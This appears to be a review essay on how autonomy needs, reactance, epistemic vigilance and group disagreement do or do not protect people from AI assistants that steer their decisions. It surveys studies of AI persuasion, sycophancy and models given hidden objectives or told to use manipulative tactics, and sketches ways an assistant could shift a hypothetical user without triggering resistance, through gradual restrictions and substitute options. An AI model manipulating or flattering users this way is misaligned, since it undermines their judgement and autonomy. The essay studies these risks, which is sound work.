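Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, cite a series of studies from the 1970s to support the view that people need autonomy for their well-being. In one of them, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin compared two floors of a nursing home. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and let them choose a plant to look after and an evening to watch a film. Residents on the other floor heard that the staff were responsible for them. They also received a plant and a film, but the nurses watered the plant and the staff picked the evening. Three weeks later,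 the residents with more control were more active and reported being happier. The study covered only one home, and it gave a little control to people who had already lost much of theirs, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens when people lose control.

Digital technology can both satisfy and frustrate the need for autonomy, with different effects on well-being, according to *What Constitutes Experiences of Autonomy in Digital Technology Use?* (2026), a review of a very broad literature. If Ruth's assistant took over too many of her decisions, she might well become less happy, but she might not realize why and could just as easily blame her new job.

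### How people push back

Reactance is quicker and has a specific target. Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* sets out its two assumptions: people believe they are free to do certain things, and when somebody threatens or removes one of those freedoms, they are often motivated to get it back.

Later researchers divided the process into four steps. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth, "You have to take this job." She already believes she is free to turn it down. She takes the remark as a threat to that freedom. She gets angry and thinks of reasons the assistant is wrong. Finally, she tries to restore her freedom, perhaps by refusing the job or by looking for information that supports staying. Researchers can observe the anger and the counterarguments more easily than the motive behind them, and Schumpe and Leander acknowledge that the motive's existence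 is still largely a theoretical assumption.

If reactance theory is right, people first perceive a threat to their freedom, and the reactance that follows then changes what they do. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, found that this two-step process fitted the data from an online experiment with 955 people better than its logical alternatives did. They also found that even an indirect request for advice can feel like pressure. When somebody hinted at wanting advice, participants felt a greater threat to their own freedom if they thought the person could have controlled the problem. They then felt more reactance and gave worse advice.

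How hard people push back depends partly on how much the freedom matters to them. Brehm later developed a general theory of motivation, which can be written roughly as:

motivation = importance of the goal × difficulty of reaching it, as long as success still seems possible

A threat makes a freedom harder to exercise, so at first it increases people's motivation to defend that freedom. But they make little effort when the obstacle is trivial and give up when it seems insurmountable. As Schumpe and Leander point out, this would explain why people react more strongly just before a restriction takes effect than afterwards.

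Worryingly, the theory implies that people are less likely to resist a gradual restriction than an abrupt one. Suppose that each week the assistant stopped showing Ruth one more local employer. Each removal would be too trivial to resist, and by the time she noticed that she had no local options left, she might already have signed a lease in the other city. The obstacle would have gone from too small to bother about to too large to overcome, without passing through the middle range in which people resist most.

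Threatened options also become more attractive. Schumpe and Leander explain this with goal systems theory, which treats goals and the ways of reaching them as linked in memory. According to the theory, an action seems less useful for a goal if it also serves another goal, and more useful if it harms another goal. If a mother advises her son to stay away from a woman he loves, pursuing the woman conflicts with his wish to please his mother, and on this theory the conflict makes the woman more appealing. Age restrictions on video games similarly make the games more appealing to the children they are meant to protect.

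The same theory suggests avoiding reactance by offering people another route to what they want instead of telling them to stop. Schumpe and several co-authors found in 2020 that thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence when they had a peaceful but exciting way to advance their cause. That is a good use of the technique, but an AI assistant could also use it on Ruth. She would be annoyed if it told her to see less of her sister. If it suggested a weekly video call, she would have another way to remain close to her sister and might not notice that she had lost a reason to stay.

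### Influence that does not feel like pressure

Reactance depends on a perceived threat, so an influence may not trigger it at all if Ruth doesn't notice the influence or takes it for help, while a harmless suggestion might trigger it if the tone is bossy. So Ruth can't reliably judge how much an influence changes what she wants by how threatening it feels.

*Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* reports an experiment on whether people fail to resist AI systems for this reason. The researchers asked 137 people to buy a T-shirt from an online shop in a scenario involving a budgeting app. For some participants, the app had no AI influence on the purchase. For others, it imposed a nudge, a reversible restriction or an irreversible one. The rest faced a covert restriction. Everyone gave feedback immediately after shopping, and again after the researchers told them about AI-supported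 decision-making and how it could be paternalistic, restricting people for their own good.

Asking twice helps to show whether people reacted mildly because they missed a restriction or because they noticed it and didn't mind. Those who missed it would probably object more once they learned what such systems can do, while the others would have less reason to change their answers. The researchers conclude that there is a "reactance deficit", meaning that people may have trouble activating their natural protection when an AI system is highly paternalistic. They argue that AI systems are opaque, so people can't easily anticipate how a system will limit them and may not notice when it does.

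The conclusion fits the theory, but the experiment is a fairly weak test of it. If the participants were split evenly, each condition had only about 27 people. They were also choosing a T-shirt, and Brehm's theory predicts little reactance over something so unimportant, whether or not the system is opaque. People may also expect a budgeting app to stop them from spending money. The same experiment with a choice of job or flat would be more informative.

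### When people can see the control

People resist software that visibly restricts them, even if they installed it for that purpose. *Designing to Support Autonomy and Reduce Psychological Reactance in Digital Self-Control Tools* (Lukoff, Lyngs and Alberts, 2022) discusses apps that help people avoid distractions, for example by locking them out of other apps during work hours. These tools often trigger reactance, and users respond by getting around the lock or doing the opposite of what they had planned. This happens even without AI, because a lock is an obvious restriction.

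Recommendations are less obvious. In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed 328 people videos of somebody using eight invented apps, including a film recommender, a navigation system and a social media app. Participants rated how far each app left the user in control and whether it might irritate the user or provoke them to do the opposite. They thought the social media app had more potential to cause such reactions, perhaps because social media is more personal and closer to people's identity. Participants were rating how somebody else might feel, so the ratings are weak evidence of what they would have done themselves.

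Half of the participants also saw a brain-like icon and a message that the app was analysing their data. This made no difference to how much autonomy they thought the user had. But the cue was weak, since participants who saw it rated the presence of AI at 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.76 for the others. Most people apparently assumed that the apps used AI anyway, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when people discover an AI system they hadn't suspected.

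In the navigation video, explaining why the app made its recommendation increased the user's perceived autonomy and reduced reactance. Across all eight apps, explanations had no clear effect. An explanation can help Ruth judge a suggestion, but it can also make her less resistant to an assistant that gives her no more choice than before. How well it protects her depends partly on whether she can use it to find a better option.

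### Being told what one will choose

An AI system might also provoke reactance just by predicting what someone will do. A prediction leaves all of Ruth's options open, but it may suggest to her that she isn't really choosing. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, describe a 1975 experiment in which Hannah and colleagues told people that a personality test had predicted which card designs they would choose. People who believed the predictions were moderately or highly accurate went against them more often than people who believed their accuracy was low.

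Gorny and colleagues offer a simple model of why people might do this. It concerns a person who is deciding how much money to give away:

U = u(x) − αx + v(p)

Here U is her overall satisfaction, x is the share she gives, u(x) is what she gains from giving it, and αx is what it costs her. The last term, v(p), is the satisfaction she gets from believing she has free will, and it grows with p, the strength of that belief. Without a prediction, her choice doesn't affect the belief, so she balances the first two terms. If an AI system predicts exactly the share she was going to give, she can strengthen her belief by giving a different share. Because she was already at the best balance, a small change barely lowers her satisfaction from the first two terms, so she makes one.

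To test this, they recruited 754 people online in the US and UK. Each had 200 points, worth £2, and decided how many to give to a stranger, which economists call the dictator game. The researchers had trained an AI model on about 15,700 earlier decisions. It used details such as age, education and income to predict whether a person would give at most a quarter of the points, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Some participants saw their prediction before deciding, while a control group knew about the model but received no prediction. In another group, someone who had already tried the model decided whether participants would see its predictions.

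Participants learned that the tool was 85.1% more accurate than a random guess. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing at random among the three ranges. But about 70% of the earlier decisions fell in the middle range, so always guessing that range would probably have been more accurate. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a tool they have been told is accurate. A tool that predicted their choices more accurately might have a stronger effect.

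People who received a prediction directly from the AI tool gave 31.5% of their points on average, compared with 35.8% in the control group. But they did not depart significantly further from the predicted range, which was the effect the researchers had preregistered. Averaged over everyone in each group, gifts fell 4.3 percentage points below the range among people who saw the AI's prediction and 2.9 points below it in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also looked separately at the 346 people who scored above the median on a questionnaire about how readily they resist pressure. Among them, seeing the AI's prediction lowered gifts by a further 3.6 points relative to the range. This is consistent with reactance, but the comparison was exploratory and needs a new experiment to confirm it.

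Some of the results are difficult to explain as defiance of a prediction. Participants whose overseer had withheld the prediction gave only about 29%, although they had no prediction to defy. Gorny and colleagues suggest that they were reciprocating what they felt was unkind treatment. The model also doesn't explain why people gave less, since they could have defied the prediction by giving more. Perhaps a range such as "between 51 and 100 points" made a gift near the bottom seem acceptable. The groups did not differ significantly in what they thought other people would give or in what they considered appropriate, which counts against this explanation without ruling it out.

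Even if reactance did cause the drop in giving, it probably didn't protect anyone's agency. Someone who gives less to prove a prediction wrong has still let the prediction influence her. If Ruth reliably did the opposite of what her assistant predicted, the assistant could get her to take the job by predicting that she would turn it down. Reactance helps her only if she then asks herself which option she prefers.

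### Satisfied needs and little control

Mitelut and colleagues doubt that these psychological needs protect people's control over their lives, because they are needs for certain feelings. The paper's example is enslaved people, who could feel close to one another, become good at forced work, and choose among their few options. Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI tools could likewise make people feel they have more choices while reducing their economic and political power.

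Enslaved people often escaped or rebelled, so whatever satisfaction they found in small choices and in each other's company did not reconcile them to their situation. Langer and Rodin's nursing home study is more troubling, because the residents became happier after gaining responsibility for a plant and a choice of film night, even though the staff still ran the home. This suggests that people can feel better after a very small increase in control, though it doesn't prove that minor choices fully satisfied the residents' need for autonomy.

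Mitelut and colleagues use the word "domestication" for an extreme outcome in which people give up most of their control over the world and receive, at best, only enough to satisfy their most basic drives. They consider the objection that some drives are too deeply rooted for an AI system to change through persuasion or manipulation. On this view, the needs for food and sleep, and perhaps also sex and company, would persist because they keep us alive or come from our genes.

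They partly agree, but say that most human goals are more malleable than this. Hunger is very hard or impossible to change, but the desire for a particular dish is easier to influence. An AI system might therefore learn which goals are easiest to change and target those first. They expect social goals to be an early target, because social life is complicated and a system could make its task easier by simplifying it. For example, a system that has to reduce complaints about inequality could partly succeed by making people care less about inequality, whereas one that has to cure cancer must deal with the disease itself.

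A fixed need may not protect people much either if they can satisfy it in a worse way. People might always need company, but Mitelut and colleagues worry that AI systems could reduce relationships to a "minimum acceptable" level. They see the replacement of real-world contact with social media as a step in this direction. Ruth will still need company after she moves, but if talking to the assistant makes her evenings less lonely, she will have less reason to call her sister.

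On this reply, people could lose a great deal while their basic drives stayed intact. Whether an AI system would put pressure on the more malleable goals depends on what its developers train it to do. The objection is still partly right, because a system that had to keep people fed, rested and in some kind of company would be limited in how it could reshape their lives.

Some people might accept such a life and ask why they should care about control if they are content. Mitelut and colleagues concede that people already give up some liberties to live together, such as the liberty to shout "fire" in a crowded theatre. They respond that it is unclear who could decide to give up nearly all human control on everyone's behalf, and that doing so might never be completely safe, even if the AI systems were safe at the time. The safety concern applies even if everyone agrees, because people who have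 given up control depend on the system continuing to treat them well, and may have no way to take control back if it stops.

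## How do people judge whom to believe, and does this work against persuasive AI?

An assistant can change Ruth's plans without pressuring her, simply by telling her things. If it says that rents in the new city are low, she has to decide whether to believe it. Psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental checks people run on what they are told and who is telling them. These checks help protect Ruth's goals as well as her beliefs, because a false belief about rents could lead her to want the job.

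### Checking the source

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people could not rely on each other as heavily as they do without some vigilance against being misled. Other people know things that we don't, but their interests rarely match ours exactly, and they sometimes gain by misleading us. The paper compares communication to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other enough to walk close together, but they also keep track of where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly. In the same way, people can trust what others tell them and stay vigilant, as long as they don't trust blindly.

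A reliable source must know the truth and be willing to share it, and both can depend on the topic and the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Working this out for every topic takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. In a 2006 experiment, Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and asked how trustworthy each person looked. The ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Such impressions may still be wrong, and people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training.

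A source's record is better evidence, and even young children use it. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before and who seem kind. By four, children can predict that a dishonest person will tell them something false. Ruth can also judge her assistant by its record, but being right about tax forms and train times is little evidence that its advice on whether to leave her sister is good.

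### Checking the message

People also compare a new claim with what they already believe. This takes little extra effort, according to Sperber and colleagues, because understanding a sentence brings some relevant beliefs to mind anyway. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know medical training takes many years, so you can't easily accept both. You have to trust Lucy less or give up your belief that Gil is a doctor.

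The check works only if the person has relevant beliefs. If Ruth knows nothing about rents in the new city, a false figure won't conflict with anything she believes. The check also works best on factual claims. When the assistant calls her weekly dinners with her sister a "comfortable routine", it has said nothing she could find false.

Some psychologists have argued that people automatically believe what they hear and reject it only afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people sentences that supposedly taught them Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the sentence was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. Other researchers found no automatic acceptance when they used statements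 whose falsehood would tell people something useful. This suggests that people will check a claim about their own salary more carefully than a passing remark.

Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier believe that the main function of reasoning is to help speakers convince doubtful listeners, and to help listeners judge whether they should be convinced. Mitelut and colleagues treat this kind of theory as grounds for pessimism, but on Sperber and Mercier's account, the listener's reasoning is a defence. The speaker's reasoning is more worrying, because the theory predicts that people will mostly look for reasons that support their own position. Ruth may therefore judge the assistant's arguments quite well, but do worse when it helps her find arguments for something she already half wants.

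### Noticing a motive

The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described another defence in their 1994 persuasion knowledge model. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, explains that people gradually learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use. When they recognise an attempt to persuade them, they question the persuader's motives and discount the claims. Unlike reactance, this does not require a threat to anyone's freedom. If a recruiter tells Ruth that the new city is wonderful, she can allow for his commission even if he does not pressure her. She would give the same remark more weight from her sister, who would prefer her to stay.

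Ruth can make this allowance only if she notices a motive. Maynard gives several reasons why she might miss one when talking to an AI system: the conversation looks like help, the system has no visible stake in her decision (although the company behind it may have one), and the system may not use the tactics she has learned to recognise.

Crook reaches a similar conclusion in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*. People judge whether something has goals by signs such as a body, self-initiated movement, and consistent behaviour over time. Recognising these signs lets them respond, as when a runner meets a growling dog and changes her route. Many AI systems lack these signs but still pursue a target very effectively, so people may not become wary of a system that works against their interests. Crook writes mainly about recommender systems, and a chatbot that answers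 in full sentences probably seems more like somebody with goals. Even so, Ruth could think of her assistant as a helper without ever asking what its developers trained it to achieve.

### Why mass persuasion mostly fails

Mercier argued in 2020 that people are much harder to persuade than we tend to assume. As Maynard summarises the evidence, people doubt new claims, especially those that conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources. Campaigns of propaganda, advertising and religious conversion have mostly failed, with a few notable exceptions. Similarly, Alexander Coppock and colleagues found that political advertisements had small effects across 59 randomised experiments, regardless of the message or audience.

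Epistemic vigilance would help explain these failures. A campaign poster usually comes from someone with an obvious motive, and it can't answer a reader's objections. A friend can find out why you doubt her claim and remind you of something you already believe that supports it, but until recently nobody could do this with millions of people at once.

An AI system can hold a conversation. Mercier's historical evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI-written posters will transform politics, but a weaker reason to dismiss the influence of AI conversation. Some of the old obstacles remain. For example, most people have little interest in discussing transport policy at length, whether with a person or a chatbot.

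### Signals that cost a machine nothing

Maynard's own argument concerns the signs people use to judge a source. Explaining a difficult subject fluently takes a person effort and knowledge, so fluency is some evidence that the speaker understands it. A language model produces fluent text whether or not the content is correct.

We can put this in terms of probability. Suppose Ruth meets a stranger and thinks there is an even chance that he understands the housing market. Suppose also that 80% of people who understand it can explain it fluently, compared with 20% of people who don't. If he explains it fluently, she should update her odds as follows:

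odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of fluency if he understands / chance of fluency if he doesn't) = 1 × (0.8 / 0.2) = 4

The odds that he understands the market are now 4 to 1, or 80%. For a language model, both chances are close to 1, so the ratio is also about 1 and her odds shouldn't change. If she judges the model as she would the stranger, she will trust it too much. The model may still deserve plenty of trust because it is usually right, but its fluency can't help her spot its wrong answers.

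Maynard makes the same argument about warmth and apparent disinterest. A person who listens patiently to Ruth's worries gives up time to do so, while an assistant can be patient with everybody without giving up anything. A person with nothing to gain from her decision has less reason to mislead her. A model may also have nothing to gain, but that doesn't make its answers accurate. Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals" because the system really has them, but they don't carry the information they would in a person.

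Nobody believes a café has the best coffee in town just because its sign says so. One could therefore object that people already know how to deal with claims that are easy to make. Maynard replies that people discount the café's claim because they can see that it took no effort to make and that the café benefits from it. But a detailed answer to Ruth's own question looks as though somebody put thought into it, and nobody obviously stands to gain.

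He suggests four ways in which AI systems could get past people's vigilance:

- **Fluency.** People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easy to process. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that this happens even when people know something that contradicts the statement, and later research found that the effect survives explicit warnings.
- **Warmth and competence without stakes.** A helpful human expert has a reputation to lose, and often shows competence by admitting its limits, as when a doctor refers a patient to a cardiologist. A language model can sound equally confident about subjects on which it had little training data.
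- **Delegated judgement.** Ruth may ask the assistant whether a recruiter's email is trustworthy, and it then does the checking that she would otherwise have done herself.
- **Sycophancy.** Training on people's ratings can teach a system to agree with its users, without the calculated flattery that people know to look out for.

The evidence for delegated judgement is weak. Maynard cites a 2025 study of 666 people in which those who used AI more often scored lower on critical thinking. He acknowledges that people less inclined to think critically may simply use AI more. The research on fluency is stronger, but most of it is not about AI. Maynard presents the whole argument as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly.

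Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable. They use AI more, and they may be overconfident about spotting its mistakes or look for the wrong ones. A programmer might catch every invented function name but not notice that the system has influenced which solutions she considers. Clever people may also be better at finding reasons for a conclusion an AI system has nudged them toward. Dan Kahan and colleagues found something similar in politics, where people who were better with numbers disagreed more along party lines. But nobody has tested the idea with AI, and Maynard points out that experienced users might instead learn when to trust it.

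### Learning to check AI

Much of people's vigilance is learned. They became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, too quickly for evolution to explain. Maynard accepts that they might learn to treat a chatbot's fluency with the same scepticism. He expects people to be less vulnerable when they know the subject, compare several sources, see the system make repeated mistakes, or know that a decision has serious consequences. Ruth's choice of job has serious consequences, but she may be less careful in the casual conversations that lead up to it.

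However, people can learn only from mistakes they discover. If the assistant gives Ruth the wrong rent, she will find out when she looks for a flat. But she may never see anything that shows her she was wrong if it persuades her that career success matters more than living near her sister.

There is some evidence that people's existing checks work on AI-written text. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), 99 Polish students each read one of three AI-written conversations about exercise and mental health and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. The scientifically accurate version averaged 5.3. A version that claimed, among other things, that exercise "detoxifies the brain" averaged 3.7, and one about electromagnetic fields from muscles averaged 3.4.

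Students who more readily admitted that their views on health could be wrong found the two pseudoscientific versions less credible, but not the accurate one. This humility did not help them recognise that the text came from an AI system, which only 62% of all students did. So people can reject bad content without knowing where it came from. The link with humility fits Maynard's suggestion that overconfidence makes people less careful. But each group had only 33 students, and nobody was trying to persuade them in a live conversation.

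### Political arguments with a chatbot

Much larger experiments have tested AI systems that do try to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for a particular position, and then gave their ratings again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as:

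effect = average final rating after a persuasive conversation − average final rating in the control group

A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is thought to be a much larger model, and 8.6 for an older version of GPT-4o. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. This supports the idea that AI can persuade people in ways that posters can't, although the conversations were also longer and contained more information.

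Larger models were more persuasive, but training and instructions could make as much difference as size. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, while the two versions of GPT-4o, probably about the same size, differed by more than 3 points. For some freely available models, the researchers added a second system that predicted which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, which increased the effect by 2.3 points.

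The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling a model to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

Personal information made surprisingly little difference. Giving models a participant's initial opinion, and in some experiments also their age, party and other details, made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. This is mildly reassuring about an assistant that has a lot of information about its user, but Ruth's assistant might have years of her messages, which could reveal much more than a short questionnaire.

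The most persuasive conversations were also less accurate. Overall, an automated fact-checking system, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

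Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, the models made more mistakes as they produced more factual claims.

A month later, people who had talked with GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. These results can't show whether people's preferences or their beliefs changed, since either would affect their ratings.

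The consent form told participants that they might talk with an AI model, and the model then argued for one side. Many could probably tell that it was trying to persuade them, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test how much recognizing this reduced the effect. Ratings still moved by around ten points, so any discounting of the model's arguments was far from complete.

### AI against skilled persuaders

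Maynard cites the 2025 experiments as evidence that AI-written messages are more persuasive than human-written ones, but those experiments included no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. In most of its experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a person.

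Randomly chosen members of the public changed their partners' ratings by 4.7 points on average. Professional fundraisers changed them by 6.9 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI systems outperformed each group by 4.6 to 8.2 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

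The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Many of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI system would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but the change was too small to rule out chance. No individual human persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI systems.

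The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The AI systems also made fewer checkable claims under these limits, averaging about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

This is evidence that AI's advantage doesn't come mainly from its fluency and warmth. The limited systems presumably still wrote polished sentences, but they lost their lead over the debaters. Participants also rated them lower, mainly on how strong their arguments were and how much participants learned from them. Ratings of how well participants felt understood fell only about half as much. But debaters are fluent too, so Maynard could still be right that fluency gives AI an advantage over ordinary speakers.

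People hardly noticed inaccuracy, which is more troubling for epistemic vigilance. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The apparent conflict with the Polish experiment may be due to the different content. Most students know enough biology to doubt that muscles realign the brain with electromagnetic fields, but few people know enough about British public spending to notice when a plausible figure is wrong.

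The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking with an AI system or ask them to guess, so the experiments can't show whether people would have been more careful if they had known. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among people who knew less (7.0 points). This does not support the idea that sophisticated users are more vulnerable. But knowing about one issue is not the same as being sophisticated, and Maynard himself expects expertise to help.

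Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could influence a choice that cost people money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more than people who had talked about something unrelated, and those who had talked with an AI system gave 21 pence more than that same comparison group. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

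The effects on political attitudes also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A single conversation with a stranger therefore seems unlikely to reshape someone's outlook. But Ruth talks with her assistant most days, and we do not yet know whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect. Her sister may also be much more persuasive than the debaters were, because she and Ruth already know and trust each other.

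### When the objective is hidden

In all of these experiments, the persuader argued openly for a position. An assistant might instead appear neutral while steering someone toward a particular option. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial of 233 people, who discussed decisions such as what to buy or how to resolve a conflict with one of three AI agents. The first tried to benefit the user, the second had a hidden objective, and the third combined a hidden objective with established psychological tactics.

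The hidden objectives influenced people's decisions and also their ratings of the options. These ratings are closer to measuring what people want than most of the measures in the political experiments. But the shifts may have been short-lived, like those in Simon and colleagues' experiments with job offers. The agent with only a hidden objective could be as effective as the one that also used psychological tactics. This is a problem for persuasion knowledge, because people who watch for manipulative tactics may miss an agent that is effective without them.

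A much larger study points in the same direction. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some then talked with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option, while others read cards that also favoured one side. Both groups then gave their view again and could take small actions, such as signing a petition or spending part of a bonus. Participants learned only at the end that some of the organisations and products were fictional.

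For some participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as creating false urgency or making people feel guilty. For others, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anybody. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. But both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, and neither was clearly more persuasive.

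The results depended heavily on the subject. In the investment task, both versions were more likely than the cards to reverse people's views about how to divide their money, and to get them to stake part of their bonus. In the policy task, both versions changed views and increased petition signing, but had no clear effect on donations. In the health task, neither version had a clear effect on what people did, and the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing views. Participants found the model repetitive on this subject, and the cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from other users.

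Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs, wants and choices. How best to divide an investment for profit is a matter of belief, whether someone prefers a supplement that works quickly or one with fewer side effects depends on what they want, and signing a petition is a choice. Participants also rated the model on qualities such as objectivity and helpfulness, but these ratings can't show whether they had worked out its goal.

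There was weak evidence that people resist some familiar tactics. They tended to change less after conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt, as we would expect if they recognised and discounted these appeals. But they tended to change more after conversations in which it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

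AI can also influence how people vote. Akbulut and colleagues describe experiments by Hause Lin and others, published in 2025, in which AI systems persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. A preference for one candidate over another is a want, but if the facts persuaded these voters, their preferences may have changed because their beliefs did.

### Changing one's mind for good reasons

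People can be vigilant and still change their minds because of good evidence. Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as a way to make trust work, which includes accepting true information. If the assistant showed Ruth accurate rents and she refused to believe them, her vigilance would have served her badly. The voters in Lin's experiments may have made better decisions after learning more about the candidates. So we can't tell from the size of a persuasive effect whether people's defences failed.

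A more informative test is whether people respond differently to good and bad evidence. The 2026 experiments with expert persuaders suggest that people often don't on unfamiliar political questions. This weakness also affects conversations with people, but an AI system can make far more claims in the same time, and nobody can check 37 claims during a 15-minute conversation.

Even perfect fact-checking would not reveal what an assistant leaves out. Suppose Ruth's assistant gives her 37 true reasons to take the job and never mentions the reasons to stay. She could verify all 37 and find nothing wrong. She would notice the omission only if she thought of the reasons to stay herself or heard them from someone else.

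## How do other people and institutions protect a person's judgement?

If Ruth's assistant leaves out the reasons to stay, her sister will probably mention them. Much of what protects people's judgement comes from other people and institutions, such as friends who disagree, advisers with a reputation to lose, and laws about how one person may influence another. These protections developed among people and work differently when the adviser is an AI system. Other people can also make someone's judgement worse, as some of the best-known experiments in social psychology show.

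### Disagreement

Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that people's tendency to look for reasons that support their own side does little harm when someone argues against them. If reasoning evolved for argument, each side can make its own best case and leave the other side to find the flaws. The theory therefore predicts that people will reason better in groups whose members disagree.

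Groups do much better than individuals on a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. About 10% of people get this right alone, but the figure reached 80% in groups.

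Discussion must help groups solve the puzzle, because their greater chance of including someone who can solve it alone doesn't fully explain their 80% success rate. If each person has a 10% chance, a group of five has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of including at least one solver, so groups would succeed only 41% of the time even if every solver persuaded the others. Mercier and Sperber note that groups can find the answer when no member had it at first, by keeping the correct parts of several wrong answers.

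Ruth's sister can't prove what Ruth should choose, but she can still find gaps in Ruth's reasons. The disagreement also has to be real, because when everyone in a group agrees from the start, nobody criticises the arguments each person adds, and the group ends up holding its view more strongly. In a later review, Mercier likewise writes that the more opinions conflict, the more people evaluate arguments instead of just producing them.

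In theory, an assistant that agrees with Ruth affects her much as a like-minded group would. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human advisers. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. ChatGPT affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. But the human advisers openly challenged the person in only 3% of conversations, so strangers don't offer much disagreement either.

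The AI system's agreeableness made no clear difference to what people did. They gave £25.80 on average after talking with it, £28.30 after talking with a person, and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance, and this was only one short conversation about a modest sum. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, without giving it anyone's preferences, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. The participants never heard that answer. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think it accommodated the user's point of view.

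The effect is clearer for advice about conflicts with other people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who talked with a flattering AI system became less willing to repair a conflict. The system's replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

Developers can build systems that disagree with users, but users may not choose them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled systems, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one, often because they felt it understood them best.

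### Reputation and second opinions

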